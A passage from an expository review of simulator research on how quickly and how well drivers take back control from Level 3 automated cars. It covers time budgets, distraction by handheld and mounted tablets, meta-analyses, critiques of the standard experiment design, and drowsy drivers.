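| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | from 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s (five or fewer studies) | from 2.15 to 2.58 s |
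| Sound, compared with a purely visual request | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) | from 2.66 to 2.15 s |
| Vibration, compared with a purely visual request | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) | from 2.15 to 1.80 s when added to a sound |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

Urgency shortens takeover times, and its effect is one of the largest. Drivers took an average of 2.25 s to take over in highly urgent situations, 3.03 s in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 s where there was no foreseeable risk of a collision. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they want to, as the psychologist Heikki Summala did for braking in ordinary cars. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A short average takeover time may therefore only mean that the experimenters gave drivers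 very little time, so it is not a good sign in itself.

Using a handheld device added 1.33 s to takeover time, while a visual task on a fixed screen or without a device added only 0.29 s. Purely auditory or mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect in the regression. Moving the arms from the task back to the wheel seems to take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars should not let drivers use handheld devices if an urgent takeover could occur, and suggest mounted displays instead.

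Drivers responded one second sooner on their second takeover than on their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested each participant in several conditions. The overall mean of 2.72 s therefore includes many responses from people who had already done a takeover or two that day. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, for example because requests arrived on a schedule.

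A lit symbol alone is a poor way to call back a driver who is looking elsewhere. Drivers responded much faster to sound or vibration, though only a handful of studies made the comparison directly. Once a car uses either one, refining the request further brings little benefit. For instance, drivers were no faster on average when the request also indicated where the hazard was. That cue could still help them steer the right way, which average takeover time does not measure.

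Age had no consistent effect. Six experiments compared younger and older groups, in one case with mean ages of 20 and 70, and found no clear difference overall. Across studies, older samples tended to be slower, but the correlation was weak (0.22) and could easily come from differences in participants and equipment. Universities with simple simulators often test students, while companies with moving simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers. The small effect of age is surprising because older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in the other task. More recent results are also mixed. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took longer and another in which they did not. Few experiments have included anyone over 80.

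The type of simulator made no significant difference in the regression either. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) grouped 36 simulator studies by their overall design and did find that simpler experiments, with basic equipment and no non-driving task, were associated with shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. Because these features occurred together, the analysis cannot separate the effect of the equipment from that of the missing task. Only eight of the 36 studies reported a crash rate.

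### How much of the extra warning drivers use up

In *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) estimated that takeover time increases by about 0.27 s for each additional second of time budget. On that estimate, a driver given 12 s of warning instead of 7 s would respond about 1.35 s later but still have about 3.65 s more to brake or change lanes.

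Other data give similar or somewhat larger figures. In the 25 papers that Eriksson reviewed, average takeover times were 2.05 s with a 4 s budget and 3.04 s with a 7 s budget, an increase of 0.33 s for each extra second of budget. Happee and colleagues' reanalysis of the BMW experiment works out at about 0.29 s. In all of these data, drivers still have most of the extra time left when they take over.

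Extending the line to budgets of 30 s or a minute would be risky. For limits other than collisions, such as the end of the automated stretch of road, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between takeover time and time budget. The correlation fell to 0.31 when they used ranks instead of values, which reduces the influence of extreme cases. A few experiments with very long budgets and very slow responses probably account for much of the difference.

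Researchers in Athens later pooled 51 studies and found a much smaller effect: takeover time rose by 1.8% per extra second of budget, or 0.05 s for a driver who takes 2.7 s. Some of their other results were the opposite of those of Zhang and colleagues. Takeover times were 10.8% shorter with each step up in traffic volume and 36.7% longer with urgent requests. The researchers suggest that dense traffic makes drivers more attentive.

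That is possible, but where the analyses disagree about traffic, comparisons within single experiments are more trustworthy. In those comparisons, drivers were slower when they had to deal with other vehicles, by 0.49 s in the meta-analysis of 129 studies and by 0.67 s in the pooled BMW data. In a regression across experiments with different roads, warnings and tasks, a difference that comes from something else can easily look like an effect of traffic, as happened with the supposedly faster complex decisions. The reversed result for urgency may have a similar cause, or may depend on which requests the researchers counted as urgent.

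The Athens analysis also found that shorter takeover times went with stronger acceleration, more weaving in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This agrees with the earlier evidence that hurried drivers respond sooner but more roughly. McDonald and colleagues found that takeover time and the quality of driving afterwards do not depend on exactly the same factors. The time budget, practice, silent failures and handheld tasks influenced both, while trust, tiredness, alcohol, the type of request and hands-free tasks also influenced quality.

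### Why a good average can hide a bad system

A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe right-skewed data such as takeover times. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a symmetrical bell curve. The median time and the standard deviation of the logarithms define the distribution, and the standard deviation sets how widely the times spread.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that takeover times in some car have a median of 4.5 s and a log standard deviation of 0.6. About two thirds of drivers then take between 2.5 and 8.2 s. The mean is 5.4 s, so an engineer who looks only at the mean might consider a budget of 7 s ample. To find the share of drivers who take longer, subtract the logarithm of the median from that of the budget and divide by the log standard deviation:

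(ln 7 − ln 4.5) / 0.6 = 0.74.

In a bell curve, 23% of cases lie more than 0.74 standard deviations above the middle, so nearly one driver in four would not have begun to steer or brake when the budget ran out. With a 10 s budget, the share would be 9%. With a 7 s budget, 44% of these drivers would miss the 4.9 s limit for stopping from 120 km/h.

With the same median, the result depends heavily on the spread:

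| Log standard deviation (median 4.5 s in each case) | Mean | Longer than 7 s | Longer than 10 s | Budget that covers 95% of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 4.7 s | 4% | 0.1% | 6.9 s |
| 0.48 | 5.0 s | 18% | 5% | 9.9 s |
| 0.60 | 5.4 s | 23% | 9% | 12.1 s |

The means differ by only 0.7 s, but the time budget that covers 95% of takeovers almost doubles. The data support the two smaller spreads. Zhang and colleagues found that in 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was typically about 1.12 times the median, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.48. The value of 0.26 matches the middle half of the Southampton times when drivers were not reading.

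That last match shows how little typical takeover times help in predicting the slowest ones. A lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 0.26 would practically never produce a time of 25.75 s, yet one occurred within a few hundred takeovers. The slowest responses probably come from a different process than the rest. Perhaps the driver waited for a quieter moment or did not take in the request. More data on typical responses would not help a designer predict such cases.

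Differences in spread of this size do occur in real experiments. Eriksson cites one by Belderbos (2015), with a budget of 10 s, in which the mean takeover times were 5.86 and 5.87 s and the standard deviations were 1.57 and 4.01 s. If the times were lognormal, fewer than 2% of drivers would have taken longer than 10 s in the first case and about 12% in the second. A reader who saw only the means would miss this difference. According to Eriksson, most of the 25 papers reported a mean, but many left out the standard deviation and the range.

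The mean is still useful, because Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation across 397 conditions. Conditions that slow drivers down on average therefore also tend to make their takeover times vary more. A change that adds half a second to the mean will usually add more than that for the slowest drivers. But Zhang and colleagues add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to say how long a safe time budget would be. Published means also leave out drivers who never responded, so the worst takeovers do not raise the average.

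If the times in the invented example came from a calm experiment like the one in Southampton, the 23% would not be a forecast of crashes, since most people take over faster when they see an obstacle ahead. To forecast crashes, a designer would need the full distribution of takeover times at the relevant level of urgency, from drivers who did not expect the request. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to publish the time of every takeover, which would at least provide the full distributions.

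### Are five to seven seconds merely convenient?

Joost de Winter, who had worked on the meta-analysis, and Neville Stanton, who had worked on the Southampton experiment, later criticized much of this research. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argued that most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving. They traced the standard design to the 2013 BMW experiment and estimated that researchers had since published at least 200 experiments of the same type.

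De Winter and colleagues suspect that so many studies chose a budget of five to seven seconds because it suits the researcher. It gives participants an exciting but manageable manoeuvre and produces a neat set of reaction times. With less time, some participants crash and leave data that are hard to analyse. With much more, responses take longer and vary more, which makes it harder to detect the effect of, say, a new warning sound.

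De Winter and colleagues also doubt that a car's sensors can reliably detect an obstacle 233 m away, as the seven-second condition at BMW assumes. If the sensors can, they argue, the car should be able to brake or steer by itself, and it makes little sense to hand a potentially fatal situation to a person who was reading a moment ago. If the automation must end at an exit or known roadworks, the car can use a map and give the driver 20 s or more. They therefore see no particular reason for choosing seven seconds.

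De Winter and colleagues also object that most experiments take it for granted that the car will request a takeover when one is needed. Participants received a request in 93% of the conditions in the meta-analysis. But in an analysis they looked at of 159,840 disengagements in automated test vehicles, the human safety driver initiated three quarters, stepping in before the system had recognised a problem. These figures show that recognising when a driver needs to take over is difficult for the automation, but they don't measure how often a finished Level 3 car would miss a hazard, because safety drivers are trained and paid to watch the road.

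Finally, the participants are wide awake. In the 91 studies in the meta-analysis that allowed an estimate, the median driving time was 36 minutes, including practice. An average takeover time of 1 to 4 s from such a session may be too optimistic for someone two hours into a night drive. De Winter and colleagues found this objection in Eugene Farber's 1999 commentary on an early simulator experiment. Farber pointed out that nobody had reason to think that people in a simulator were as alert, or as drowsy, as they would be in a real automated car.

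They also doubt that the field has discovered much. Research on braking in ordinary cars, some of it from the 1930s, had already shown that people respond more slowly when they are distracted, surprised or faced with a complicated choice. Only five of the 119 publications in the meta-analysis cited the best-known review of that research. This complaint is partly unfair, since a manufacturer who knows that distraction slows people down still doesn't know whether using a tablet delays a driver by a quarter of a second or by more than a second.

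De Winter and colleagues list the objections that reviewers and colleagues raised, with their own replies. The main ones are these:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Takeover experiments measure much more than time, including eye movements and acceptance. | The 2013 experiment already measured gaze and quality, and many measures depend on one another: a late response leaves less time for a good one. |
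| They have tested many warnings, situations and levels of traffic. | These are mostly variations on the same unrealistic surprise, with five to seven seconds to respond. |
| Many of the researchers work with car manufacturers. | They often use a manufacturer's simulator, but seldom the situations its cars have met in field tests. |
| At lower speeds, the sensors need not see 233 m ahead. | Most experiments take place on motorways, many of them at 130 km/h. |
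| Future cars may issue requests more dependably. | Drivers can't rely on requests unless they are perfect, and a car with perfect requests could just as well drive itself entirely. |
| It is useful to know what budget is sufficient. | Then it is odd that only a handful of studies have tried more than 15 s. |
| Too little research on drowsiness is a reason for more takeover experiments. | Even long sessions make people faster through practice, so drowsiness may need observation of everyday driving instead. |
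| Findings from manual driving do not carry over to automated driving. | If results depend so much on context, researchers should use real automated cars and not simulators. |

They agree with the broader objection that the research has taught people a great deal, but say it has done so within narrow bounds. They do not blame individual researchers. They took part enthusiastically in the same kind of work for years, and they admit that hindsight may affect their view.

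The reply about speed is unconvincing because it describes what researchers have simulated rather than what manufacturers build. Soares and colleagues note that manufacturers tried to make early Level 3 systems acceptably safe by restricting them to low speeds, as in traffic jams. At 60 km/h, a car travels 117 m in seven seconds, half the distance that de Winter and colleagues consider doubtful. The claim that a car with perfect takeover requests could drive itself entirely is also too strong, because a car might recognise every construction site in good time and still be unable to follow the hand signals of a worker directing traffic there.

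They also overstate what the Southampton experiment showed when they write that it confirmed time budgets of five or seven seconds to be insufficient. Its drivers faced no deadline or hazard, and the researchers had told them to wait until they felt safe. Their times show how long people take when they can choose when to take over. The experiment was not designed to test whether the slowest drivers would have been just as slow with a stationary car in the lane ahead.

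The objection about alertness is harder to dismiss. In a few experiments, people drove for one and a half to three hours. They grew tired but could still take over quickly, though practice over several takeovers may have offset the effect of tiredness. Staging a single takeover at the end avoids this problem but yields only one response per person, so an experimenter would need a large sample to see the slow end of the distribution.

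## How reading, typing and watching videos change the takeover

Most participants in takeover experiments are wide awake but busy with another task, such as an artificial search task or Tetris. A non-driving task can interfere with a takeover by taking the driver's eyes off the road, occupying their hands or adding mental load. A hands-free phone call only adds mental load, a film on a fixed screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road, and typing on a handheld tablet does all three. Designers need to know which effect matters most because the remedies differ. A mount, for instance, frees the driver's hands, but the driver can still be absorbed in a text.

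### Email, news and video

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, suggested that distraction slows drivers' mental processing but not their hand movements. In a moving simulator at Daimler, 89 drivers typed short texts and searched the internet on a screen in the centre console while the car drove itself. They looked at the screen for an average of 12.6 s at a time, compared with 1.1 s in a field study of people entering addresses while driving manually. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the vehicle ahead swerved around a broken-down car. Traffic filled the next lane, so the drivers had to brake.

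The researchers grouped the drivers by how they had divided their attention in the last minute before the takeover request. Among the 20 who had looked up least, the longest spell without looking at the road averaged 44 s. These drivers began to brake after 2.31 s, and 45% of them crashed. The 33 who had looked up most began to brake after 1.63 s, and 15% crashed. The groups did not differ in how soon they touched the wheel, which took 1.14 s on average. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that people reach for the wheel almost by reflex and lose time afterwards, while they work out what is happening. However, the drivers chose how often to look up, so those who seldom did may have been less careful people.

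Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, avoided this problem by assigning the tasks. In the same simulator, 68 drivers answered an email, read a business article and watched a science programme, in varying order, on a touchscreen fixed to the centre console. Another 11 had no task. The 79 participants had a mean age of 40, and each took over four times in about half an hour.

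The main test took place at 120 km/h on a curve where the lane markings faded. The automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked, or after four seconds if the driver did neither. A gust of wind from the right then pushed the car for ten seconds.

None of the tasks significantly affected when the drivers' hands reached the wheel. The time until the automation switched off did not differ significantly either (p = 0.06), but that measure is hard to interpret because 37% of the drivers, including 56% of those watching the video, let the four seconds run out. Among drivers who intervened sooner, the video group took 3.02 s and the undistracted group 1.86 s. This difference was significant but is based on only about seven drivers in each group. Excluding the drivers who waited probably also makes the video group look faster than it was.

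The clearest effect was on steering. During the gust, undistracted drivers were 20 cm from the centre of the lane on average, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading and 29 cm for those who had been watching the video. Both differences were significant, though hardly dangerous. Nobody crashed, and a car 1.9 m wide centred in a 3.75 m lane has more than 90 cm to spare on each side.

Drivers who had been writing an email did not differ significantly from undistracted drivers on any measure, although they rated email the most distracting task (15.8 on a scale of 20, against 10.1 for the video). Zeeb and colleagues suggest that typing keeps people active and has natural pauses, whereas watching a video makes them passive. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the drivers with nothing to do, who should have been the least alert, took over best.

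The last takeover shows more directly what distracted drivers miss, because drivers who looked at the road could prepare for it before it began. The car slowed to 80 km/h about a kilometre before its lane ended at roadworks. Of the undistracted drivers, 36% took over before the car asked them to, compared with 11% of those writing an email, 5% of those watching the video and none of those reading the news.

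Distracted drivers returned their hands to the wheel as quickly as undistracted drivers but then steered worse, which fits the idea that drivers move their hands before they understand the situation. But Zeeb and colleagues did not measure understanding, and the similar hand times are weak evidence that the movement is a reflex. With only 11 undistracted drivers, they could detect only large effects and might easily have missed a delay of 0.3 s.

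### A tablet in the hand

The screen in that experiment left the drivers' hands free. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, Zeeb, Härtel and colleagues (2017) had 79 drivers read or proofread a long text on a tablet. About half of them held the tablet, and the others used it in a mount. Another 16 drivers had no task. This time the takeovers were urgent. In one, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways, and in the other, another car cut in and braked.

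| Average | No task | Mounted tablet | Handheld tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust: hands on the wheel | 1.17 s | 1.48 s | 2.19 s |
| Gust: first steering | 1.98 s | 2.25 s | 2.80 s |
| Gust: largest distance from lane centre | 0.83 m | 0.97 m | 1.37 m |
| Car cuts in: hands on the wheel | 1.55 s | 1.58 s | 2.20 s |
| Car cuts in: first braking | 2.83 s | 2.91 s | 3.13 s |
| Car cuts in: smallest gap | 11.1 m | 11.0 m | 8.5 m |

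Holding the tablet delayed steering by 0.55 s compared with using it in a mount. This is less than the average of 1.33 s that Zhang and colleagues found for handheld devices, but it still affected safety. Assuming a lane width of 3.75 m, the average driver with a handheld tablet drifted more than 40 cm into the next lane, while drivers with a mounted tablet ended up roughly on the line. When the other car cut in, holding the tablet made less difference, presumably because people brake with their feet. The differences in braking time were not significant, and the differences in the gap to the other car were borderline significant.

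Drivers with a handheld tablet even looked at the road later in the gust, after 1.32 s instead of 0.95 s. Video recordings showed that about a third of them put the tablet away before doing anything else. These drivers did not look up until 2.04 s after the request or steer until 3.43 s. Those who put the tablet down while taking over looked up after 0.92 s, as soon as drivers with a mounted tablet, and steered after 2.54 s. Much of the delay therefore came from the minority who put the tablet away first. A shelf or pocket within easy reach or an instruction to drop the device might help them.

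In the gust, people who had been reading took longer to reach for the wheel than people with no task. This surprised Zeeb and colleagues, whose reflex theory predicted no difference, but about half of the readers were holding a tablet. Among those with a mounted tablet, the delay was 0.31 s in the gust, not quite significant (p = 0.08), and 0.03 s when the car cut in. Drivers with nothing to put down therefore seem to return their hands to the wheel at about the usual speed, perhaps with a small delay, while those holding something are clearly slower.

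Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt, in *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance*, varied how drivers received a task and responded to it. Wandtner's doctoral thesis, *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (2018), reports four simulator experiments. Visual tasks that kept the hands busy did the most harm, particularly when the driver also had to put down a handheld object. A task that drivers heard and answered aloud did little harm. Drivers also dropped the visual and manual tasks more consistently at the takeover request than the spoken one. Wandtner takes this as a sign that people know which tasks distract them. The ratings of email and video suggest otherwise, although people may judge a task more accurately when deciding whether they can continue it while driving than when rating it.

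### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Drivers who watch the road while thinking about something else can take as long to respond as drivers who look away. Radlmayr and colleagues compared the memory task, which leaves the eyes free, with the visual search task in the BMW simulator. The two groups responded equally fast on average, and the memory group was 0.1 to 0.2 s slower in three of the four events.

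The search group crashed far more often than the memory group when traffic blocked the lanes on both sides. The memory group may have already known that cars were alongside, though the obstacle appeared too suddenly for anyone to see it coming. Looking at the road seems to have helped drivers choose what to do, but not start sooner. Radlmayr and colleagues warn designers of driver monitoring that a camera can show that a driver's eyes are open and directed at the road, but not that the driver is aware of the traffic.

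The comparison does not fully separate the effects of visual and mental work. Before each takeover, drivers in both groups also had to press a button whenever a small device on the neck vibrated, so the search group had some extra mental work.

The proofreading task in the 2017 experiment isolates the effect of mental load better. Readers and proofreaders both had to look at a text, and about half of each group held the tablet, but the proofreaders also had to find a spelling mistake about every 25 words and rated their task as more demanding. In the gust, the proofreaders first steered after 2.66 s and drifted 1.28 m from the centre of the lane, compared with 2.39 s and 1.06 m for the readers. Neither difference was significant. When the car cut in, the proofreaders began to brake slightly sooner (2.98 s against 3.06 s).

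So extra mental load may delay steering a little, but the experiment found no evidence that it delays braking. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that deeply absorbed people brake instinctively to gain time, as drivers with a short time budget did at BMW. When the car cut in, 64% of the proofreaders braked without steering, compared with 38% of the readers, though this difference was not quite significant either. Alternatively, anyone may be able to see at once that a car cutting in calls for braking, whereas the gust takes more thought. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because it changed both the hazard and the right response to it.

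### In control before looking in the mirror

A driver can switch the automation off without knowing what is in the next lane. For *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, which the German insurers published in 2017, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed drivers' first glances at the mirror and speedometer as well as their actions. They regard these glances as signs that a driver is becoming aware of the situation again.

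Their 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, sat in a fixed simulator in Braunschweig. One group drove manually and heard a warning at the points where the others received a takeover request. A second group watched the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose Tetris because it is hard to stop playing. Each person went through five situations on drives of about five minutes. The automated car kept driving safely until the driver switched the automation off, and stopped by itself if the driver took longer than ten seconds.

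| Response | Time by which 90% of Tetris players had made it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First looks at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

These times are much longer than the averages in other experiments because they describe the slower drivers in the most distracted group. The drivers also had little reason to hurry while the car was still handling the driving. Even so, drivers who had been watching the automation were much faster, and 90% of them had their hands on the wheel within about 2.5 s.

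The distracted drivers' glances came up to 5 s later than those of manual drivers. Since the manual drivers also took many seconds to look, the 12 to 15 s can't be simply the time it takes to regain awareness. The manual drivers may have checked the mirror shortly before the warning and seen no need to do so again. The extra delay of up to 5 s is therefore a better measure of the effect of automation and a game. It could still be an underestimate, because people can look at a mirror without taking anything in.

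The lag didn't lead to obviously worse driving. After the takeover, distracted drivers braked for critical events as promptly as manual drivers, kept as much distance from the car ahead, and had about as many collisions and critical situations. They also drove somewhat more slowly, which may have partly made up for what they had missed.

Kuehn and colleagues conclude that a takeover period must exceed eight seconds for at least 90% of drivers to respond correctly. That matches the time by which 90% had switched the automation off. By the researchers' measure of awareness, however, some of these drivers would take control several seconds before checking the traffic behind them. A longer warning would help only if drivers used it to look around. The recommendation that the car briefly describe the situation, and keep its emergency braking and other assistance ready after the takeover, may therefore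 matter as much as the eight seconds.

### What the pooled results show

In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) combined the results of Level 3 experiments to estimate how much different features of a task delay the takeover. They expressed each delay in standard deviations of takeover time.

| Comparison | Studies | Delay in standard deviations |
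|---|---|---|
| Active task instead of watching the automation | 12 | 0.66 |
| Something to put away before taking over | 11 | 0.63 |
| Visual instead of non-visual task | 9 | 0.33 |
| Task that uses different mental processes from driving | 22 | 0.10 |

If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, having to put something away adds about 0.6 s to the takeover and a visual task adds about 0.3 s. How much a task resembles driving mentally makes little difference. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind delay the takeover, and that tasks that also occupy the hands delay it more. Most of the other factors it examined had no significant effect.

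An earlier meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2020) also covered only Level 3. According to Shi and Bengler, it examined how the time budget, non-driving tasks and the information a driver receives affect the takeover. They also credit Weaver and DeLucia with the view that a Level 3 driver switches from one task to another, unlike someone who drives and uses a phone at the same time. The many findings on phone use in ordinary cars therefore may not apply directly to takeovers. A Level 3 driver can stop using the phone completely, but then has to start driving with little idea of what has been happening.

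The 2022 and 2024 meta-analyses are about takeover time. They support the advice to keep drivers' hands free, but they can't show whether a driver who has been watching a film steers as well as one who has been watching the road. The 2016 experiment suggests that a task can affect steering even when it has little effect on takeover time.

### Why experiments disagree

Some researchers find that non-driving tasks delay drivers' responses, some find that only the quality of driving suffers, and some have even found faster responses in drivers with a task. These findings probably differ largely because some takeovers are more urgent than others. A driver who needs an extra half second to understand the scene but has several seconds to spare can take over as soon as a driver without a task. In the non-urgent takeovers of 2016, many drivers waited for the automation to switch itself off, which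 would have hidden such a delay. In the urgent ones of 2017, drivers had no time to wait, and tasks delayed their steering.

The measured effect of a task also depends on the comparison group. Drivers without a task are usually watching the road, but after a long, dull drive they may be half asleep, and drivers kept awake by a task can then look quicker. How drivers adapt varies between experiments. In the first of Wandtner's experiments, they avoided engaging in a task shortly before a takeover they could predict. An experimenter who makes drivers continue a task until the takeover request prevents this and will probably find a larger effect.

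Tasks with the same label can also differ in how much they disturb driving. Zeeb and colleagues cite research on manual driving in which mental arithmetic, a common stand-in for a phone call, disturbed driving much more than a real conversation did. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, therefore tested three everyday tasks on a test track, with members of the public in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle.

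Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) argue in *PADA-AD Test* that results are hard to compare because every researcher uses different situations, tasks and procedures. They propose a standard simulator test lasting about 15 minutes. Drivers work on a set task while the car travels at 100 km/h, and they receive 12 takeover requests. In eight cases, they have to change lanes within 8 s, sometimes across two lanes and sometimes with a faster car approaching from behind. In the other four, they can stay in their lane, so they can't learn to change lanes by reflex. Obstacles and cars behind appear only when the request is issued, so drivers gain no advantage by glancing up early.

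The test would make comparisons between warning systems much fairer. It is less suited to measuring how much distraction matters on the road, because it removes one of the main benefits of looking up. Twelve takeovers in 15 minutes also give drivers far more practice than they would get in a real car.

### Which drivers cope best

Differences between drivers doing the same task can be larger than the difference between the averages for two tasks. In the 2016 experiment, drivers who were slow to put their hands on the wheel in one takeover tended to be slow in the next. The correlation rose from 0.35 between the first two takeovers to 0.62 between the last two. Drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, looked up about 0.3 s sooner in the last takeover than in the first, while regular users' times did not change.

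Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tried to predict from mental tests who would manage a difficult takeover. They analysed 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, who each faced one critical event in a simulator. The drivers read a moving text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. The text stopped, and two seconds later the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first would soon be in the blind spot. The driver could pull out between them, slow down to pull out behind both, or stop.

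Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and moved over after both cars had passed. The successful drivers remembered the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles better when asked afterwards to mark them on a diagram. This supports the idea that understanding the scene is the hard part of taking over, although a crash might also have disturbed a driver's memory.

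The researchers had given everyone nine tests of attention, memory and coordination. The best predictor of success was spatial memory, which they measured by having people repeat a sequence of squares that lit up on a grid. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of avoiding a crash by 56%. Skill at following a moving ball with a computer mouse raised them by 42%, and higher annual mileage by 24%. Age and years with a licence did not help predict the outcome.

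More surprisingly, people who were good at ignoring distractions or stopping an action they had already begun were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people concentrated so well on the text that they ignored the road and then found it harder to switch to driving. But an earlier experiment they cite, in which drivers listened to their task and could keep their eyes on the road, found no link between these abilities and takeovers.

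These results are too weak for deciding who may use a Level 3 car. The prediction was right for 71% of the drivers, but predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right for 56%. It also missed 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. The researchers chose their five predictors by comparing all 32,767 combinations of 15 measures on the same drivers, which makes it easy to find a combination that fits by luck. They shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how well chance would do, but only for the five predictors they had already chosen. Testing the prediction on new drivers would show whether it is still right about 71% of the time.

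## Drivers who are drowsy or have just been woken

On a long, quiet motorway, a driver with nothing to do may grow drowsy, and one who was reading may stop and doze off. Drowsy drivers seem to reach for the wheel about as quickly as alert ones. Drivers woken by a takeover request need much longer, and then drive badly for several minutes.

### Fatigue, drowsiness, sleep and sleep inertia

Researchers do not agree on where fatigue ends and drowsiness begins, as Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues (2017) note in *Highly automated driving: How to get the driver drowsy*. Roughly, fatigue is the need for rest, and drowsiness is the transition from wakefulness to sleep.

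In *Fahrerspezifische Aspekte beim hochautomatisierten Fahren* (driver-related aspects of highly automated driving), Feldhütter, Hecht and Bengler use a model with three kinds of fatigue. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep or a late hour, and active fatigue from demanding work such as driving in confusing traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monotony and having too little to do, so it is the kind that automated driving encourages.

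Sleep has a light stage (N1), a stable stage (N2), a deep stage (N3) and REM sleep, the stage of vivid dreams. Sleep inertia is the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. It can last up to 30 minutes and is usually worst after deep sleep.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | The driver's own rating, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) | The question interrupts the driver and may rouse them |
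| Observer rating | Slow blinks, yawning, a fixed stare | Depends on the observers' skill |
| Eyelid closure (PERCLOS) | Share of a minute with the eyes at least 80% closed | Can mistake looking down for closing the eyes |
| Brain recording (EEG) | Electrical waves: slow delta waves dominate deep sleep, fast beta waves accompany alertness | Needs electrodes on the head |

A value above 12.5% on the eyelid measure indicates moderate tiredness, and a value above 25% indicates strong tiredness. Feldhütter and colleagues had to discard the measure for drivers who were doing another task, because most of them held a phone or tablet at or below the height of the steering wheel. The measure therefore doesn't work for people using a Level 3 car as intended.

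### How soon idle drivers get drowsy

Steering and watching for hazards keep a driver busy. When the car takes over these tasks, little is left to keep a tired person awake. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes three simulator experiments in which 59 people drove for 48 minutes and also spent 48 minutes supervising a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel, much as at Level 2. The word "unmasks" implies that people were already sleepy and that driving had been hiding it.

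Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, studied Level 3 instead. In 2016, 60 people aged 18 to 87 drove in a fixed simulator in Braunschweig, half of them manually and half with automation that they did not have to monitor. Nobody had a phone or any other task. Half of each group had slept for about five hours and came in the evening, while the others had slept for almost eight and came during the day. Trained observers rated each driver's tiredness from 0 to 8 every five minutes. The conference paper *Asleep behind the automated wheel* gives the averages:

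| Average tiredness rating | After 5 min | After 15 min | After 35 min | After 55 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | 1.5 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Automated, rested | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Manual, short of sleep | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | – |
| Manual, rested | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

From 15 minutes on, drivers who were short of sleep received a takeover request or warning as soon as they reached level 3, moderate tiredness, and left the ratings. The later averages for tired manual drivers are therefore probably too low, and half of these drivers reached level 3 after about 40 minutes. Dashes mark times by which half of the group had left. Rested drivers with automation became more tired than rested manual drivers ever did, so lack of sleep can't be the whole explanation, though it clearly makes drivers tired sooner.

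The takeover request came as heavy rain set in, and five seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Sleep-deprived drivers switched the automation off after 3.2 s on average (standard deviation 2.1 s) and rested drivers after 2.4 s (standard deviation 0.9 s). About 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers accounted for their group's slower average. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tiredness because the rested drivers had been sitting idle for an hour and were by then about as tired as the others. The experiment had no group that was both alert and driving with automation.

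UDV's *Tiredness and level 3* (2017), the German insurers' report on the experiment, instead compares the tired drivers with the alert Tetris players of the insurers' earlier study. Both groups took about the same time to switch off the automation and to check the mirror and speedometer. The tired drivers, who had nothing to put down, were much faster to return their hands and feet to the controls, with 90% doing so within 3 to 4 s, compared with 6 to 7 s for the Tetris players.

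UDV recommends 12 to 15 s of warning because 90% of tired drivers had looked at the mirror and speedometer by then. But manual drivers were also slow to look, as in the earlier study. They first glanced at the speedometer after 10.4 s on average, compared with 12.2 s for drivers with automation, so automation and tiredness together account for less than two seconds of the delay. The tired drivers also coped with the braking car about as well as manual drivers, though they more often stayed behind it instead of overtaking.

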